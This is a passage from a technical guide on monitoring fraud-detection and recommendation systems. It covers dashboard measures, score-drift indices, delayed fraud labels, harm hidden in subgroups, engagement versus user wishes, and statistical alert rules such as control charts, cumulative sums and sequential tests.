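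Comparisons with a holdout group are less accurate when users affect one another. *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026) considers features that link two users and work only if neither is in the holdout. If a fifth of users are held out, those who receive a new feature in a small test get only about 80% of the intended exposure, so the test understates the feature's effect unless the team corrects for this. Holdouts also leave some people with an older system for months. That is acceptable when the result is slightly worse film recommendations, but a fix that keeps assault videos out of feeds should go to everyone at once.

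## Choosing what the dashboard shows

A long-term holdout can reveal harm months after it began. Day to day, the people monitoring a system rely on a dashboard of summary figures, and they are unlikely to notice a problem that doesn't change any of those figures.

### Four layers of measures

A dashboard is easier to read if it has four layers, each for a different question.

| Question | Fraud system | Recommender | When the figures arrive |
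|---|---|---|---|
| Is it running? | Response time, missing data, share of payments handled by the fallback | The same, for requests to fill a feed | Seconds |
| Are its inputs and scores changing? | Amounts, countries, account ages, spread of scores | Kinds of clip uploaded, predicted viewing times | Minutes to hours |
| What is it doing? | Refusal rate, requests for a code, flagged cases | Views by category, views of demoted clips, concentration of reach | Minutes to hours |
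| What were the results? | Confirmed fraud, false declines, complaints | Exposure to rule-breaking content, user reports, surveys | Hours to months |

The fallback is the simpler or earlier system that takes over when the main one is off or fails to answer in time.

A fault usually appears in the top rows first. Tax and colleagues give the example of another team making the customer's age optional on a registration page, although the fraud model uses it. Suppose the model treats a missing age as suspicious. Within an hour, the share of payments with no age might jump from 1% to 40%. Scores and refusals rise next, and complaints come in over the following days. Confirmed fraud doesn't change for weeks and may then fall, because the system has been refusing more payments of every kind. Someone who watched only confirmed fraud would conclude that the model had improved.

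A field can also change meaning without going missing, as when a temperature switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Comparing new values with old ones catches this, but it also flags changes in customer behaviour. The remedy is to repair the data in the first case and retrain the model in the second.

#### Whether the system is running

Ordinary computer monitoring covers only part of the first layer. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, a review of 44 studies, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out that a model's performance can decline while processor and memory use stay normal.

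Average response time can mislead as well. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026) describes a fraud model that the payment company Ant International began using for small-business payments in June 2026. The model has 120 milliseconds to produce a score and takes 47 on average, but the slowest 1% of scores take more than 80. At a company with 10 million payments a day, the slowest 1% would be 100,000 payments. If they ran out of time, the fallback would decide them without customers noticing, so the share of payments it handles may be the only sign that the main model has stopped working for some of them.

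A dashboard that tracks missing data needs to show how much is normally missing. In Ant's tests, 77% of small-business payments came with no transaction history, so a high rate of missing histories was normal. But the 23% with a history accounted for about 86% of the risk. If the history feed failed, the share without a history would rise from 77% to 100%, and the model would lose information about the payments with most of the risk.

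#### What the system is doing

A fraud team needs to read the refusal rate alongside other figures. Suppose refusals rise from 2% to 3% of payments. If flagged cases also rise and reviewers find fraud in the usual share of them, thieves are probably attacking. If reviewers find mostly honest customers and complaints double, the system is probably at fault. Complaints undercount false declines, so the dashboard should also show an estimate of false declines from the let-through sample.

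For a recommender, the random samples of views described earlier show how often users see rule-breaking content and legal but worrying clips. User reports are more informative as a rate per million views than as a total, because the total rises with traffic.

The team should also check whether demotions work. To demote a clip is to show it to fewer people without removing it. Suppose a demotion should cut a clip's views by 80%, and views fall from 10,000 one day to 5,000 the next. That looks like a partial success, but clips fade anyway. If similar clips that nobody demoted fell to 6,000, the demotion removed only 1,000 views, or 17%, and something is broken. (A fault in Facebook's ranking, discussed below, is a real example.)

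Concentration of reach is the share of views that goes to the most popular clips, such as the top 1%. If it climbs from 50% to 70%, each bad choice among those clips reaches more people, and most creators lose some of their audience. A cup final can also raise the figure for a day, so a rise is a reason to look closer but doesn't prove a fault.

### Whether the scores have shifted

The population stability index (PSI) condenses a change in the distribution of scores into one number. The team divides the scores into bands and compares each band's current share of payments, *a*, with its share in a reference period, *e*:

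PSI = sum over the bands of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. If a band grows, both factors are positive, and if it shrinks, both are negative, so every change adds to the total. Here are the phone shop's scores in three bands:

| Score | Reference share, *e* | Current share, *a* | (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 90% | 85% | −0.05 × −0.057 = 0.003 |
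| 0.10–0.60 | 8% | 11% | 0.03 × 0.318 = 0.010 |
| Above 0.60 | 2% | 4% | 0.02 × 0.693 = 0.014 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.026 |

(The terms add up to 0.027 only because of rounding.) A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a substantial change. By that standard the distribution is stable, even though the share of payments that the shop reviews or blocks has doubled. The index stays low because the top band is so small. For it to pass 0.25, the three shares would have to move to something like 70%, 20% and 10%. A fraud team should therefore display the share in each band next to the index.

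Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check credit-scoring models, because they may have to wait a year to learn which borrowers default. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) call the index something of an industry standard, but find rules of thumb hard to justify statistically. Formal significance tests aren't an easy replacement, because with millions of payments they pick up differences too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues also warn that two inputs can shift in opposite directions and leave the average predicted risk unchanged. It therefore makes sense to calculate the index for the main inputs as well as the score. If a band is empty in either period, the formula has no finite value, and the usual remedy is to merge that band with a neighbouring one.

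The reference period has to be comparable to the period being monitored. A team that compares Sunday with an average weekday will see a shift every weekend. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), Lucas, Portier and colleagues studied 92 days of Belgian card payments made in shops in 2015. For every pair of days, they trained a model to predict which day a payment came from. The more accurate the model was, the more the two days differed. The days fell into four groups that almost matched the calendar: working days, Saturdays with most Fridays, Sundays with public holidays, and weekdays in the school holidays.

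#### Why stable scores don't prove a stable error rate

A model calculates its score from the features of a payment, so a fraudulent payment with the same features as an honest one gets the same score. Suppose the shop approves 900,000 payments that score below 0.10, and 0.1% of them are fraudulent. Thieves then learn to imitate regular customers, and the fraudulent share rises to 0.3%. If the number of payments in each band stays the same, the PSI is zero, even though undetected frauds have risen from 900 to 2,700.

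Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this on the IEEE-CIS payments by introducing artificial drift and withholding the labels for 30 to 180 days. A combination of indicators detected the drift every time the features changed. It missed the drift when only the relationship between the features and fraud changed, which no method that uses only features can detect.

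Some software estimates a model's accuracy without labels by treating its scores as true probabilities. If 1,000 approved payments have an average score of 0.02, the software estimates that about 20 of them are fraudulent. But new fraud methods make the scores stop matching actual fraud rates, and Solozobov warns that the estimates then typically make the model look better than it is. The team needs labels to detect this kind of drift, and most labels arrive late.

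### Early figures and late ones

The refusal rate and the PSI are leading figures, meaning they move early but measure the outcome only indirectly. Confirmed fraud measures the outcome itself but arrives late, which makes it a lagging figure.

Early fraud warnings fall in between. Card issuers send them through networks such as Visa and Mastercard when they suspect a payment is fraudulent. Stripe's *How disputes work* says that about 40% of Visa and Mastercard warnings become fraud disputes if the shop doesn't refund the payment. The team should keep checking warnings against the disputes that follow, because the share varies by card network, and if issuers start sending warnings more readily, the count will rise even if fraud doesn't.

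The delay depends on the kind of payment. For the Pix simulation, Zeimarani and colleagues assumed that about a third of victims report after a median of 20 minutes and the rest after a median of five days. Card disputes are much slower. Stripe's *Measuring disputes* explains that cardholders can dispute a charge for up to 120 days and sometimes longer, and Stripe's *Turning disputes into recovered revenue* gives 540 days as the extreme.

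#### Fraud that only seems to fall

Suppose an online shop approves 100,000 payments a month. At the end of July, its dashboard shows confirmed fraud by the month of the payment: 200 cases in April, 180 in May, 168 in June and 90 in July. Customers have had far less time to dispute July's payments than April's, so the drop of more than half may not mean that fraud has fallen. The team can correct for this by recording how many frauds it knew about when each month's payments were the same age.

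| Month of payment | Known at month's end | One month later | Two months later | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 60 | 140 | 180 | 200 |
| May | 60 | 140 | 180 | |
| June | 72 | 168 | | |
| July | 90 | | | |

The dashboard was showing the last number in each row. In the first column, fraud known at month's end rose 50%, from 60 to 90. The June figure after one month was also higher, at 168 against 140.

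The shop can also use the table to forecast July's total. At the end of April, it knew of 60 of that month's eventual 200 frauds, or 30%. If July follows the same pattern, its 90 known frauds will eventually reach about 90 / 0.30 = 300. Chance variation in the 90 alone gives a range of roughly 240 to 360.

The forecast fails if disputes start arriving at a different speed. If banks began sending customers a phone notification for every payment in July, and 45% of frauds were known by the end of the month, 90 known cases would imply a total of 200, the same as in April. The team can test for this by looking at how quickly disputes arrive after payment, or by waiting a month for the next column.

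Counting frauds by the date of the dispute avoids the false fall, but the rate can then drop simply because sales grow. In Stripe's example, a shop takes 1,000 payments in a week and receives 10 disputes, of which only 3 concern that week's payments. Its "dispute activity" is 1%, and its "dispute rate", which counts disputes by date of payment, is 0.3% so far. If the shop then has a sale and takes 2,000 payments at the same risk, it might receive 6 disputes about new payments and 7 about old ones. Dispute activity would fall to 0.65%, below the 0.75% that the card industry treats as excessive. A shop has to watch dispute activity because the card networks monitor it, but the dispute rate, compared between payments of the same age, is better evidence about the fraud system.

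Ant faced the same delay when it compared models. It divided payments at random among three models. For its small-business test, it counted reports up to 25 October on payments made between 3 August and 14 October. By then, the oldest payments had had 83 days to be disputed and the newest only 11. The absolute rates were therefore too low, but the comparison was fair because each model had payments from the same dates. The new model's rate of chargebacks, the refunds that follow disputes, was 28% lower than the regularly retrained older model's, with a 95% range of 11% to 42%. The gap could still narrow if the new model is better mainly at stopping frauds that victims report quickly.

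### Averages that hide harm to one group

An average can stay the same while one group of customers fares much worse. Suppose 2% of a company's honest payments come from customers in one country, and a new model goes live at the end of May.

| Honest payments from | Number a month | Falsely declined in May | Falsely declined in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country | 2,000 | 20 (1%) | 120 (6%) |
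| Everywhere else | 98,000 | 980 (1%) | 882 (0.9%) |
| All customers | 100,000 | 1,000 (1.0%) | 1,002 (1.0%) |

The false decline rate for the small group has risen sixfold, but a slight improvement for everyone else cancels this out, so a chart of the overall rate would be flat.

Splitting the figures by country would reveal the harm if the company knew about every false decline, but it doesn't. As noted earlier, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 20 payments from a group this small. At a 6% rate, there is a 29% chance that the system wrongly declined none of those 20. At the old 1% rate, there is an 18% chance that it wrongly declined at least one. With so few payments, the team could hardly tell which rate applied. With 200 payments from the group, the team would expect 12 false declines at the new rate and 2 at the old one.

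Splitting the data many ways also produces false discoveries. Twenty countries, five payment methods and four age bands make 400 groups, of which about 20 would stand out by chance at the usual 5% level. A team can limit this by choosing the most important groups in advance, sampling more from them, and combining several weeks of data before drawing conclusions. Waiting for more data delays the discovery of real harm, so the team may want to act sooner on a large gap than on a small one.

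Dashboards make it easier to split data by some characteristics than by others. Adyen's *dispute and fraud monitoring* page lists filters for the merchant account, the card issuer's country and the payment method. Race and sex are often missing because shops rarely collect them, as Tax and colleagues note. Thieves can also fake some characteristics, such as the country they connect from.

Even a correct split can mislead if the company's tools treat the groups differently. *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of Meta's conduct in Israel and Palestine by the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility. Meta proactively detected potentially rule-breaking Arabic content at a much higher rate than Hebrew content, probably because it had software to find hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. A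 chart of detections by language would have made Arabic speakers look more hostile whether or not they were. A random sample of content views in each language would not depend on which software the company had built.

### What counts as a good result

A company has to decide which results it wants before it can measure them, and this is a value judgement that statistics can't settle. Suppose the phone shop lowers its threshold and refuses another 1,000 payments a month, of which 100 are fraudulent and 900 honest. At $100 a fraud, losses fall by $10,000. If each false decline costs the shop $15, as in the earlier example, the 900 false declines cost it $13,500. A dashboard that showed only fraud losses would make this look like a success. The $15 is also only the shop's loss, and leaves out the trouble for a customer who needed the phone that day.

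A team can make the loss figure harder to game by setting a fixed limit on how often the system may intervene. In the second stage of Ant's small-business test, each model could intervene in only 0.5% of payments, so none could reduce fraud simply by stopping more customers.

#### Engagement and what users say they want

Recommendation teams face a harder version of this problem because their most plentiful data measure engagement (whether people click, watch, reply or share). Cunningham reports in *Ranking by Engagement* that people whose feeds rank posts by predicted engagement consistently spend more time on a site, and are more likely to keep using it, than people who see posts in chronological order. This is a reason to use engagement data, but people may return to something they would rather use less.

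*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The researchers mixed the tweets together and asked the user about each one. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers typically vary), and more hostility to the user's political opponents, by 0.24.

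Overall, users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones (0.06), but they wanted its political tweets less (−0.18). The study therefore shows a mismatch between engagement and what users want only for political content, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Ranking the same tweets by what users said they wanted reduced anger, but it had the drawback of mostly removing tweets from the other political side.

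Engagement also partly measures the recommender's own choices. In *The Ranking Effect* (2025), an experiment with 585 people and a simulated Reddit feed, moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds of engagement by about 40%. If 20% of people engaged with the post at the top, about 13% would engage with it in the lower position. The post's position didn't change how good, relevant or trustworthy people thought it was. A team that treats clicks as approval will therefore overrate whatever the system already puts first.

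Smaller studies have asked people to describe or build the feed they want. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants designed a feed for an invented person and found it more satisfying than one built for engagement. The researchers excluded people without this gap between what they wanted and what they engaged with, so the study doesn't show how common the gap is. People may also favour a feed they made themselves. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed based on an interview about their wishes 48% of the time and the standard feed 29% of the time. When they set out their wishes through a structured manual method, they preferred the resulting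 feed 33% of the time and the standard feed 28% of the time, so the way a site asks people what they want seems to matter.

The largest test found that the possible goals can conflict. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, changed the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X users for six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people at random to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, which promoted constructive posts, reliable news or content with appeal across party lines. Taking the five together:

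| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Hostility between political sides | Down 0.03 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | Down 0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | Down 0.2 minutes a day |
| Time on X | Up 0.32 minutes a day |
| Users' ratings of their experience | Down 0.04 standard deviations |
| Well-being | No detectable change |

A team at X that monitored only time spent would call the new feeds an improvement, a team that relied on the experience survey would reject them, and a team that cared most about political hostility would keep them. All the effects were small, and the researchers could change feeds only on desktop computers, although most people use social media on their phones. The measures don't always conflict, since the version that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced hostility by 0.04 standard deviations without a significant fall in users' ratings.

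#### Which question to ask users

Surveys are the most direct way to find out what users think of a feed, but choosing the question is another value judgement. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes three questions that Meta tested in 18 countries, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers each. One asked whether a video was worth the viewer's time, another whether it matched her interests, and the third how likely she was to return for more like it. The third predicted whether people came back the next day better than the other two questions or any record of engagement. That makes it useful to a company that wants people to return, but a viewer who regrets an hour of videos may truthfully say that she will be back tomorrow. "Was this video worth your time?" is a better question for learning whether people value what they watch.

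Meta's survey method is worth copying whichever question a team chooses. The survey appeared at random after videos, including ones people had skipped, because asking only those who watched to the end would leave out the people who disliked a video most. Meta also weighted the answers to correct for differences between people who respond and people who don't.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that few sites use surveys to choose what to recommend. A site can still show survey results on its dashboard without changing how it ranks videos. If 2,000 randomly chosen viewers answer each week and 20% say a video was barely or not at all worth their time, the margin of error is under two percentage points. If an update then raised viewing time but pushed that share to 25%, the dashboard would show the change within a week or two.

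## Setting alert thresholds

Nobody can watch a dashboard all day, so software has to notify someone when a figure leaves its normal range. A threshold set too close to normal sends the team alerts about chance variation, while one set too far away can let a fault harm customers for days before anyone hears of it.

### The control chart

A control chart plots a figure over time between two limits that chance alone rarely crosses. Suppose a payment company handles 50,000 payments an hour and normally refuses 2% of them. The number refused varies from hour to hour even when nothing has changed. If payments are independent, the standard deviation of the hourly refusal rate is

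√(0.02 × 0.98 / 50,000) = 0.00063, or 0.063 percentage points.

The usual limits, called three-sigma limits, lie three standard deviations either side of the normal rate, which here means 1.81% and 2.19%. Chance alone takes the rate outside them in about 0.27% of hours, or one hour in 370, so a team that checks every hour gets a false alarm about every 15 days.

### Why real traffic varies more

Payments are not independent. If they came in groups of ten that the system always approved or refused together, as when a thief tries one card ten times, 50,000 payments would carry only as much information as 5,000, and the standard deviation would be 0.20 points instead of 0.063. The normal rate also varies with the hour, day and season.

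With large numbers, this extra variation makes the formula's limits too narrow. *Chapter 14 Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*, from an online textbook, gives 20 weeks of figures from emergency departments in Britain's National Health Service, which saw 95.3% of about 280,000 patients a week within four hours. The formula puts the limits at about 95.2% and 95.4%. Sixteen of the 20 weeks fall outside them, so a manager who trusted the limits would investigate most weeks.

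The remedy is to measure the variation instead of assuming it, as Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, recommends. For hourly refusals, his method works like this:

1. For each past hour, subtract the long-run rate from that hour's rate and divide by the standard deviation from the formula.
2. Find the average size of the difference between each result and the next.
3. Divide that average by 1.128, which converts it into a standard deviation.
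4. Multiply the distance from the normal rate to each limit by the result.

For the hospital figures, the multiplier is about 10.6. This widens the limits to roughly 94.0% and 96.6%, so all 20 weeks fall inside them. If the payment company's multiplier were 1.6, its standard deviation would be 0.10 points and its limits would be 1.7% and 2.3%. The later examples use these figures. The team should exclude known incidents from the past data, because old faults would widen the limits and help hide new ones.

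Some of the variation is predictable, and the team can remove it by comparing similar periods. Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro (2019), in *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams*, suggest comparing the latest payments with those from the same hours on previous days. Weekends and holidays need their own comparisons, as the Belgian card payments showed. A year has only 52 Sundays, so the team may have to pool similar hours to get enough data.

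Pinto and colleagues tested a simpler way to use past data at Feedzai, which makes fraud detection software. Their alert compared the scores of the latest half-day of payments with those of the previous three days, and usually fired when the difference was larger than 95% of past differences. Such a threshold guarantees alerts, because 5% of past differences exceed it whether or not anything was wrong.

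Data scientists who worked with the payments rated 100 reports, 52 from alerts and 48 from quiet periods. Overall, they were more confident that the alerts were real, but they did not see clearer patterns in them. At one of the two companies, their first ratings were nearly the same for alerts and quiet periods. The researchers suspect the threshold there was too low for the months before a new model went live, because the release had changed what was normal.

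A team therefore has to recalculate its limits after each release, but the software shouldn't apply new limits automatically. If a faulty model raises refusals from 2% to 3% and the software adopts 3% as the new normal, the alert will stop even though the harm continues. Someone should confirm that the new level is acceptable before the limits change.

### Watching many figures

Suppose the company splits its refusal rate by country, payment method and type of shop into 500 segments, and checks each one hourly against three-sigma limits. Even when nothing is wrong, it will get about 32 false alarms a day (500 × 24 × 0.0027).

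Small segments make false alarms more frequent. If each segment has 100 payments an hour, the normal number of refusals is two and the upper limit is about six. Chance alone produces seven or more in 0.4% of hours, or 49 false alarms a day across the 500 segments. Even if the refusal rate in one segment doubled, the chart would raise an alert in only about one hour in nine.

Several remedies reduce the number of messages. The table assumes that segments are independent and large enough for the usual limits.

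| Remedy | Messages a day when nothing is wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | |
| Combine each hour's alerts into one message | 18 | The errors remain, in fewer messages |
| Watch only the 20 most important segments | 1.3 | Nobody sees faults in the other 480 |
| Widen the limits to four standard deviations | 0.8 | Smaller changes take longer to detect |
| Limit false discoveries to 10% of each hour's alerts | 2.4 | A change in a single segment needs stronger evidence |

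Combining alerts does little to reduce false alarms from chance variation, but it helps in a real incident. If a broken data feed increases refusals in 40 countries, one message that lists all 40 is more useful than 40 messages.

The last remedy controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of alerts that are false. In the standard Benjamini-Hochberg method, the software calculates each segment's p-value, which is the chance of a figure at least this unusual if nothing has changed. It ranks the segments from the smallest p-value up, finds the largest rank *k* at which the p-value is no more than *k* × 0.10/500, and issues alerts for the first *k* segments. The method suits faults that spread across many segments, because a p-value of 0.004 (about 2.9 standard deviations) is enough when 20 segments change together, while a segment that changes alone needs 0.0002 (about 3.7 standard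 deviations).

A 10% limit on the false discovery rate offers less protection when nothing has changed. Every alert is then false, so the limit allows a 10% chance of at least one false alert each hour. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that this problem is unavoidable if a monitor is bound to raise a false alarm eventually, because a team that waits for the first alert when nothing has changed will always find that it is false. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that procedures that hold the false discovery rate down indefinitely can also be very slow to detect a change that happens late, because their thresholds rise over time.

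Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead let the permitted error grow with the time spent monitoring. A team that monitors for 30 days, or 720 hourly checks, and accepts a 10% false discovery rate over that period would set its level at 0.10/720, or about 0.014% an hour. If nothing changes, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 7,200 hours, or 300 days. They also note that a monitor can often raise an alarm sooner if it combines weak evidence from many segments and doesn't have to identify which ones changed. A team could use one such alert for the whole system and have an analyst find the affected segments.

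### Adding up small deviations

A control chart judges each hour separately, so a rate that stays slightly high for days may never cross the limit. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) rule adds the deviations together. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a statistics textbook, gives the steps:

1. Subtract the normal rate from the current rate and divide by the standard deviation.
2. Subtract half the size of the shift worth catching. For a shift of one standard deviation, subtract 0.5.
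3. Add the result to the running total, and if the total is below zero, set it to zero.
4. Issue an alert when the total exceeds 5.

A second total does the same for falls. Here is the rule applied to seven hours at the payment company, with a normal rate of 2% and a standard deviation of 0.10 points:

| Hour | Refusal rate | Standard deviations above normal | After subtracting 0.5 | Running total |
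|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.95% | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.08% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2.15% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.22% | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.05% | 0.5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 2.20% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 2.17% | 1.7 | 1.2 | 5.7 |

The rule issues an alert in the seventh hour, although no hour reached the control chart's limit of 2.3%.

The textbook compares the average number of checks each method needs before it raises an alarm:

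| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Control chart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

A more detailed table from JMP, a maker of statistical software, shows that the two methods are equally fast at detecting a shift of just above 2.5 standard deviations. For a small lasting rise of 0.10 percentage points, or 50 extra refusals an hour, the control chart takes 44 hours on average and the cumulative sum about 10. Over the additional 34 hours, about 1,700 extra payments are refused. For a sudden jump to 2.3% or more, the control chart is slightly faster.

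The textbook says that people often run both together, which brings a false alarm roughly every nine days instead of every 15 with the control chart alone. Another option is a weighted average that favours recent hours. Each hour, the team adds 0.4 times the new rate to 0.6 times the previous average. With limits that give one false alarm in 370 checks, this method takes 13 checks to catch a shift of one standard deviation and two to catch a shift of three. That is nearly as good as using both rules.

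After a repair, the team can start the running total at 2.5 instead of zero in case the fault is still there. They then detect a one-standard-deviation shift after an average of 6.4 checks instead of 10.4. False alarms become only slightly more frequent, with an average of one every 430 checks instead of every 465.

These averages assume that each hour's deviation is independent of the last. But a busy evening can push several hours up together, and the cumulative sum will then rise as it would for a lasting shift. The team can find out how often this happens by running the rule on past quiet periods.

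### Tests that allow continuous checking

A common statistical test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm each time it runs. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that someone who runs such a test daily will almost certainly see false alarms within a year. With independent tests, there would be about 18. Checking more often increases the risk. When Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, repeated a standard test after every new observation, it raised a false alarm on 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

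Newer tests keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm within a fixed limit, however often the team checks the results. Such a test tracks the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with £1 and bets that the refusal rate has risen from 2% to 2.4%. Each refused payment multiplies her money by 0.024/0.020, or 1.2, and each approved payment multiplies it by 0.976/0.980, or about 0.996. If the rate is still 2%, she breaks even on average, and the chance that she ever reaches £20 is at most one in 20. The software therefore issues an alert when she reaches £20.

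If the rate really has risen to 2.4%, she reaches the threshold after about 7,800 payments on average, or nine minutes at 50,000 an hour. By the approximation in *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), the wait grows with the logarithm of the threshold, so cutting the false alarm risk from 5% to 1% raises the threshold to £100 and the average wait to 12,000 payments.

A lifetime guarantee makes late changes harder to detect. Farran's method places a separate bet on every possible starting time for a change and gives later ones less weight. A bet on a change at the first observation has to grow 40-fold to trigger an alert by itself, while one on a change at the thousandth has to grow 20-million-fold. If the evidence builds at a steady rate, the later bet needs about four and a half times as many observations to trigger an alert.

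The guarantee also covers only chance variation around a steady rate. In the payment example, an ordinary evening hour at 2.3% would trigger the alert in about 20 minutes. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used a test of this kind to decide when software should adjust its forecasts of series such as electricity use, weather and road traffic. On ideal simulated data, the test raised a false alarm in at most one run out of 60. On the real series, it raised an alarm in all 135 runs, although a valid 5% limit would allow only about seven false alarms. The real series had no planted errors but could have contained natural changes, so some of the alarms may have been correct.

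Han and Qu also ran the whole system on simulated data with no change in it, and the test raised false alarms in all 60 runs. Each repeated alarm made the software adjust more aggressively, which made the error about 12 times larger during one disturbance in the weather data. Han and Qu advise counting alarms on clean data before relying on the guarantee.

#### More fraud or a worse model

Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, uses continuous testing to separate errors in a model's predicted total from errors in its ranking, which can look alike on a dashboard. When interest rates fall, more people repay their mortgages early, so a model that predicts early repayment gets the total wrong even if it still ranks borrowers well. Xu's method takes the number of early repayments each month as given and tests only whether they came from the borrowers with the higher scores.

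On American mortgages from 2016 onwards, the alert for the predicted total fired in January 2018 for both a model retrained every year and one left unchanged since 2015. The main test of the ranking never fired for either model, so the first response would be to correct the predicted total. In April 2018, a more sensitive rule detected that the unchanged model's scores had become less informative. When nothing has changed, that rule raises a false alarm at most once every 20 months on average.

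A fraud team could use the same method in December, when a rise in confirmed fraud may only reflect more fraud attempts. But the method needs labels, which fraud teams get late.

### Alerts based on confirmed fraud

Fraud labels arrive 30 to 180 days after the decision, according to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), so an alert that depends on them can be months late. The team can use the labels that have arrived if it compares payments of the same age, but this leaves it with fewer cases.

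At the end of a month, the shop in the previous section normally knows of 60 frauds from that month, and three months later it knows of 200. If only chance affects these counts, their standard deviations are about √60 and √200, so upper limits three standard deviations above them are 83 and 242.

| Rise in fraud in July | Known on 31 July (limit 83) | Known on 31 October (limit 242) |
|---|---|---|
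| 50% | 90, alert | 300, alert |
| 25% | 75, no alert | 250, alert |

The shop learns of the larger rise at the end of July and of the smaller one three months later. The repair adds more delay because, as Solozobov notes, banks must test and approve software changes before using them.

Some labels never arrive. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a case in which the number of confirmed fraudsters stopped rising while the detection method kept flagging new users. The paper attributes the gap to missing labels rather than to a growing number of false positives. An alert based only on confirmed fraud would not have fired.

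Until labels arrive, the team can set alerts on card issuers' early warnings, on the share of flagged cases that reviewers find fraudulent, or on a shift in the scores. These signals also react to things other than fraud, such as a sale that may shift the scores or a change of reviewers that can alter the share they find fraudulent. Auditing a random sample of approved payments is slower and costs more, but doesn't depend on the scores.

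### Attackers who stay below the limit

Thieves can avoid an alert by working slowly, and better statistics reduce this problem but don't remove it. Suppose a thief tests stolen card numbers at the payment company, and the system refuses 25 attempts an hour, which is half a standard deviation. On average, the control chart takes 155 hours to raise an alarm, or about 3,900 refused attempts. The cumulative sum takes 38 hours, or 950 refused attempts. If the thief halves the pace, JMP's table gives 139 hours for the cumulative sum, or about 1,700 refused attempts.

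A thief can discover an action threshold by trying payments until one fails. The alert threshold is harder to discover, because the thief can't see the company's totals. But if the company always tightens its rules when an attack reaches a certain size, the thief can learn to keep attacks just below that size. And a thief who imitates honest customers may not change the scores at all. The team should therefore keep its alert thresholds confidential and choose audit samples at random, so that a thief can't predict which payments a person will check.

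### A procedure for setting an alert

The statistics can't decide which changes matter. A team can settle that first and then choose a rule to match:

1. Name the harm that the alert should catch.
2. Choose the smallest change worth catching.
3. Decide how long that change may go unnoticed.
4. Decide how many false alarms are tolerable. (How people respond to frequent ones comes up later.)
5. Choose a rule and replay it on quiet periods and past incidents.
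6. Name an owner and the first thing that person should do.
7. Review the alert regularly, especially if it never fires.

Teams often seem to neglect the sixth step. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed studies and found that monitoring tools often detect a problem but rarely connect it to the person accountable for dealing with it.

The procedure gives different alerts for the payment company's refusals and for violent videos on the site with 200 million daily views.

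| | Refused payments | Views of assault videos |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The system refuses honest customers | People see an assault they didn't choose to watch |
| Smallest change worth catching | A jump of 0.3 points, or a lasting rise of 0.1 | A doubling from one view in 100,000, or a sudden tenfold rise |
| Tolerable delay | About two hours for the jump, a day for the rise | A week for the doubling, a day for the tenfold rise |
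| Tolerable false alarms | One a week | Three a year |
| Rule | Control chart and cumulative sum, hourly | Count of assaults found in the daily sample |
| Owner | Fraud analyst on duty | Safety manager on duty |
| First action | Check for a new model, rule or threshold | Watch the clips and find out how they spread |

#### Refused payments

The control chart takes two hours on average to catch a jump of 0.3 points, and the cumulative sum takes about ten to catch a lasting rise of 0.1. Together they should produce a false alarm about every nine days, which is within the limit of one a week.

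The team then replays both rules on 26 quiet weeks from the past year and should see about 21 alerts. If it sees 60, real traffic varies more than the rules assume, and the limits need to be wider. The team also replays past incidents, such as the day the customer's age disappeared from the data, and notes how soon each alert would have come. A rule that would have missed the year's worst incident isn't good enough, however few false alarms it gives.

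#### Violent videos

In the earlier sampling example, reviewers checked 2,000 views from a high-risk group each day and found an average of 1.6 assaults a day. Three-sigma limits are unreliable with so few cases, so the team should calculate probabilities directly from the counts.

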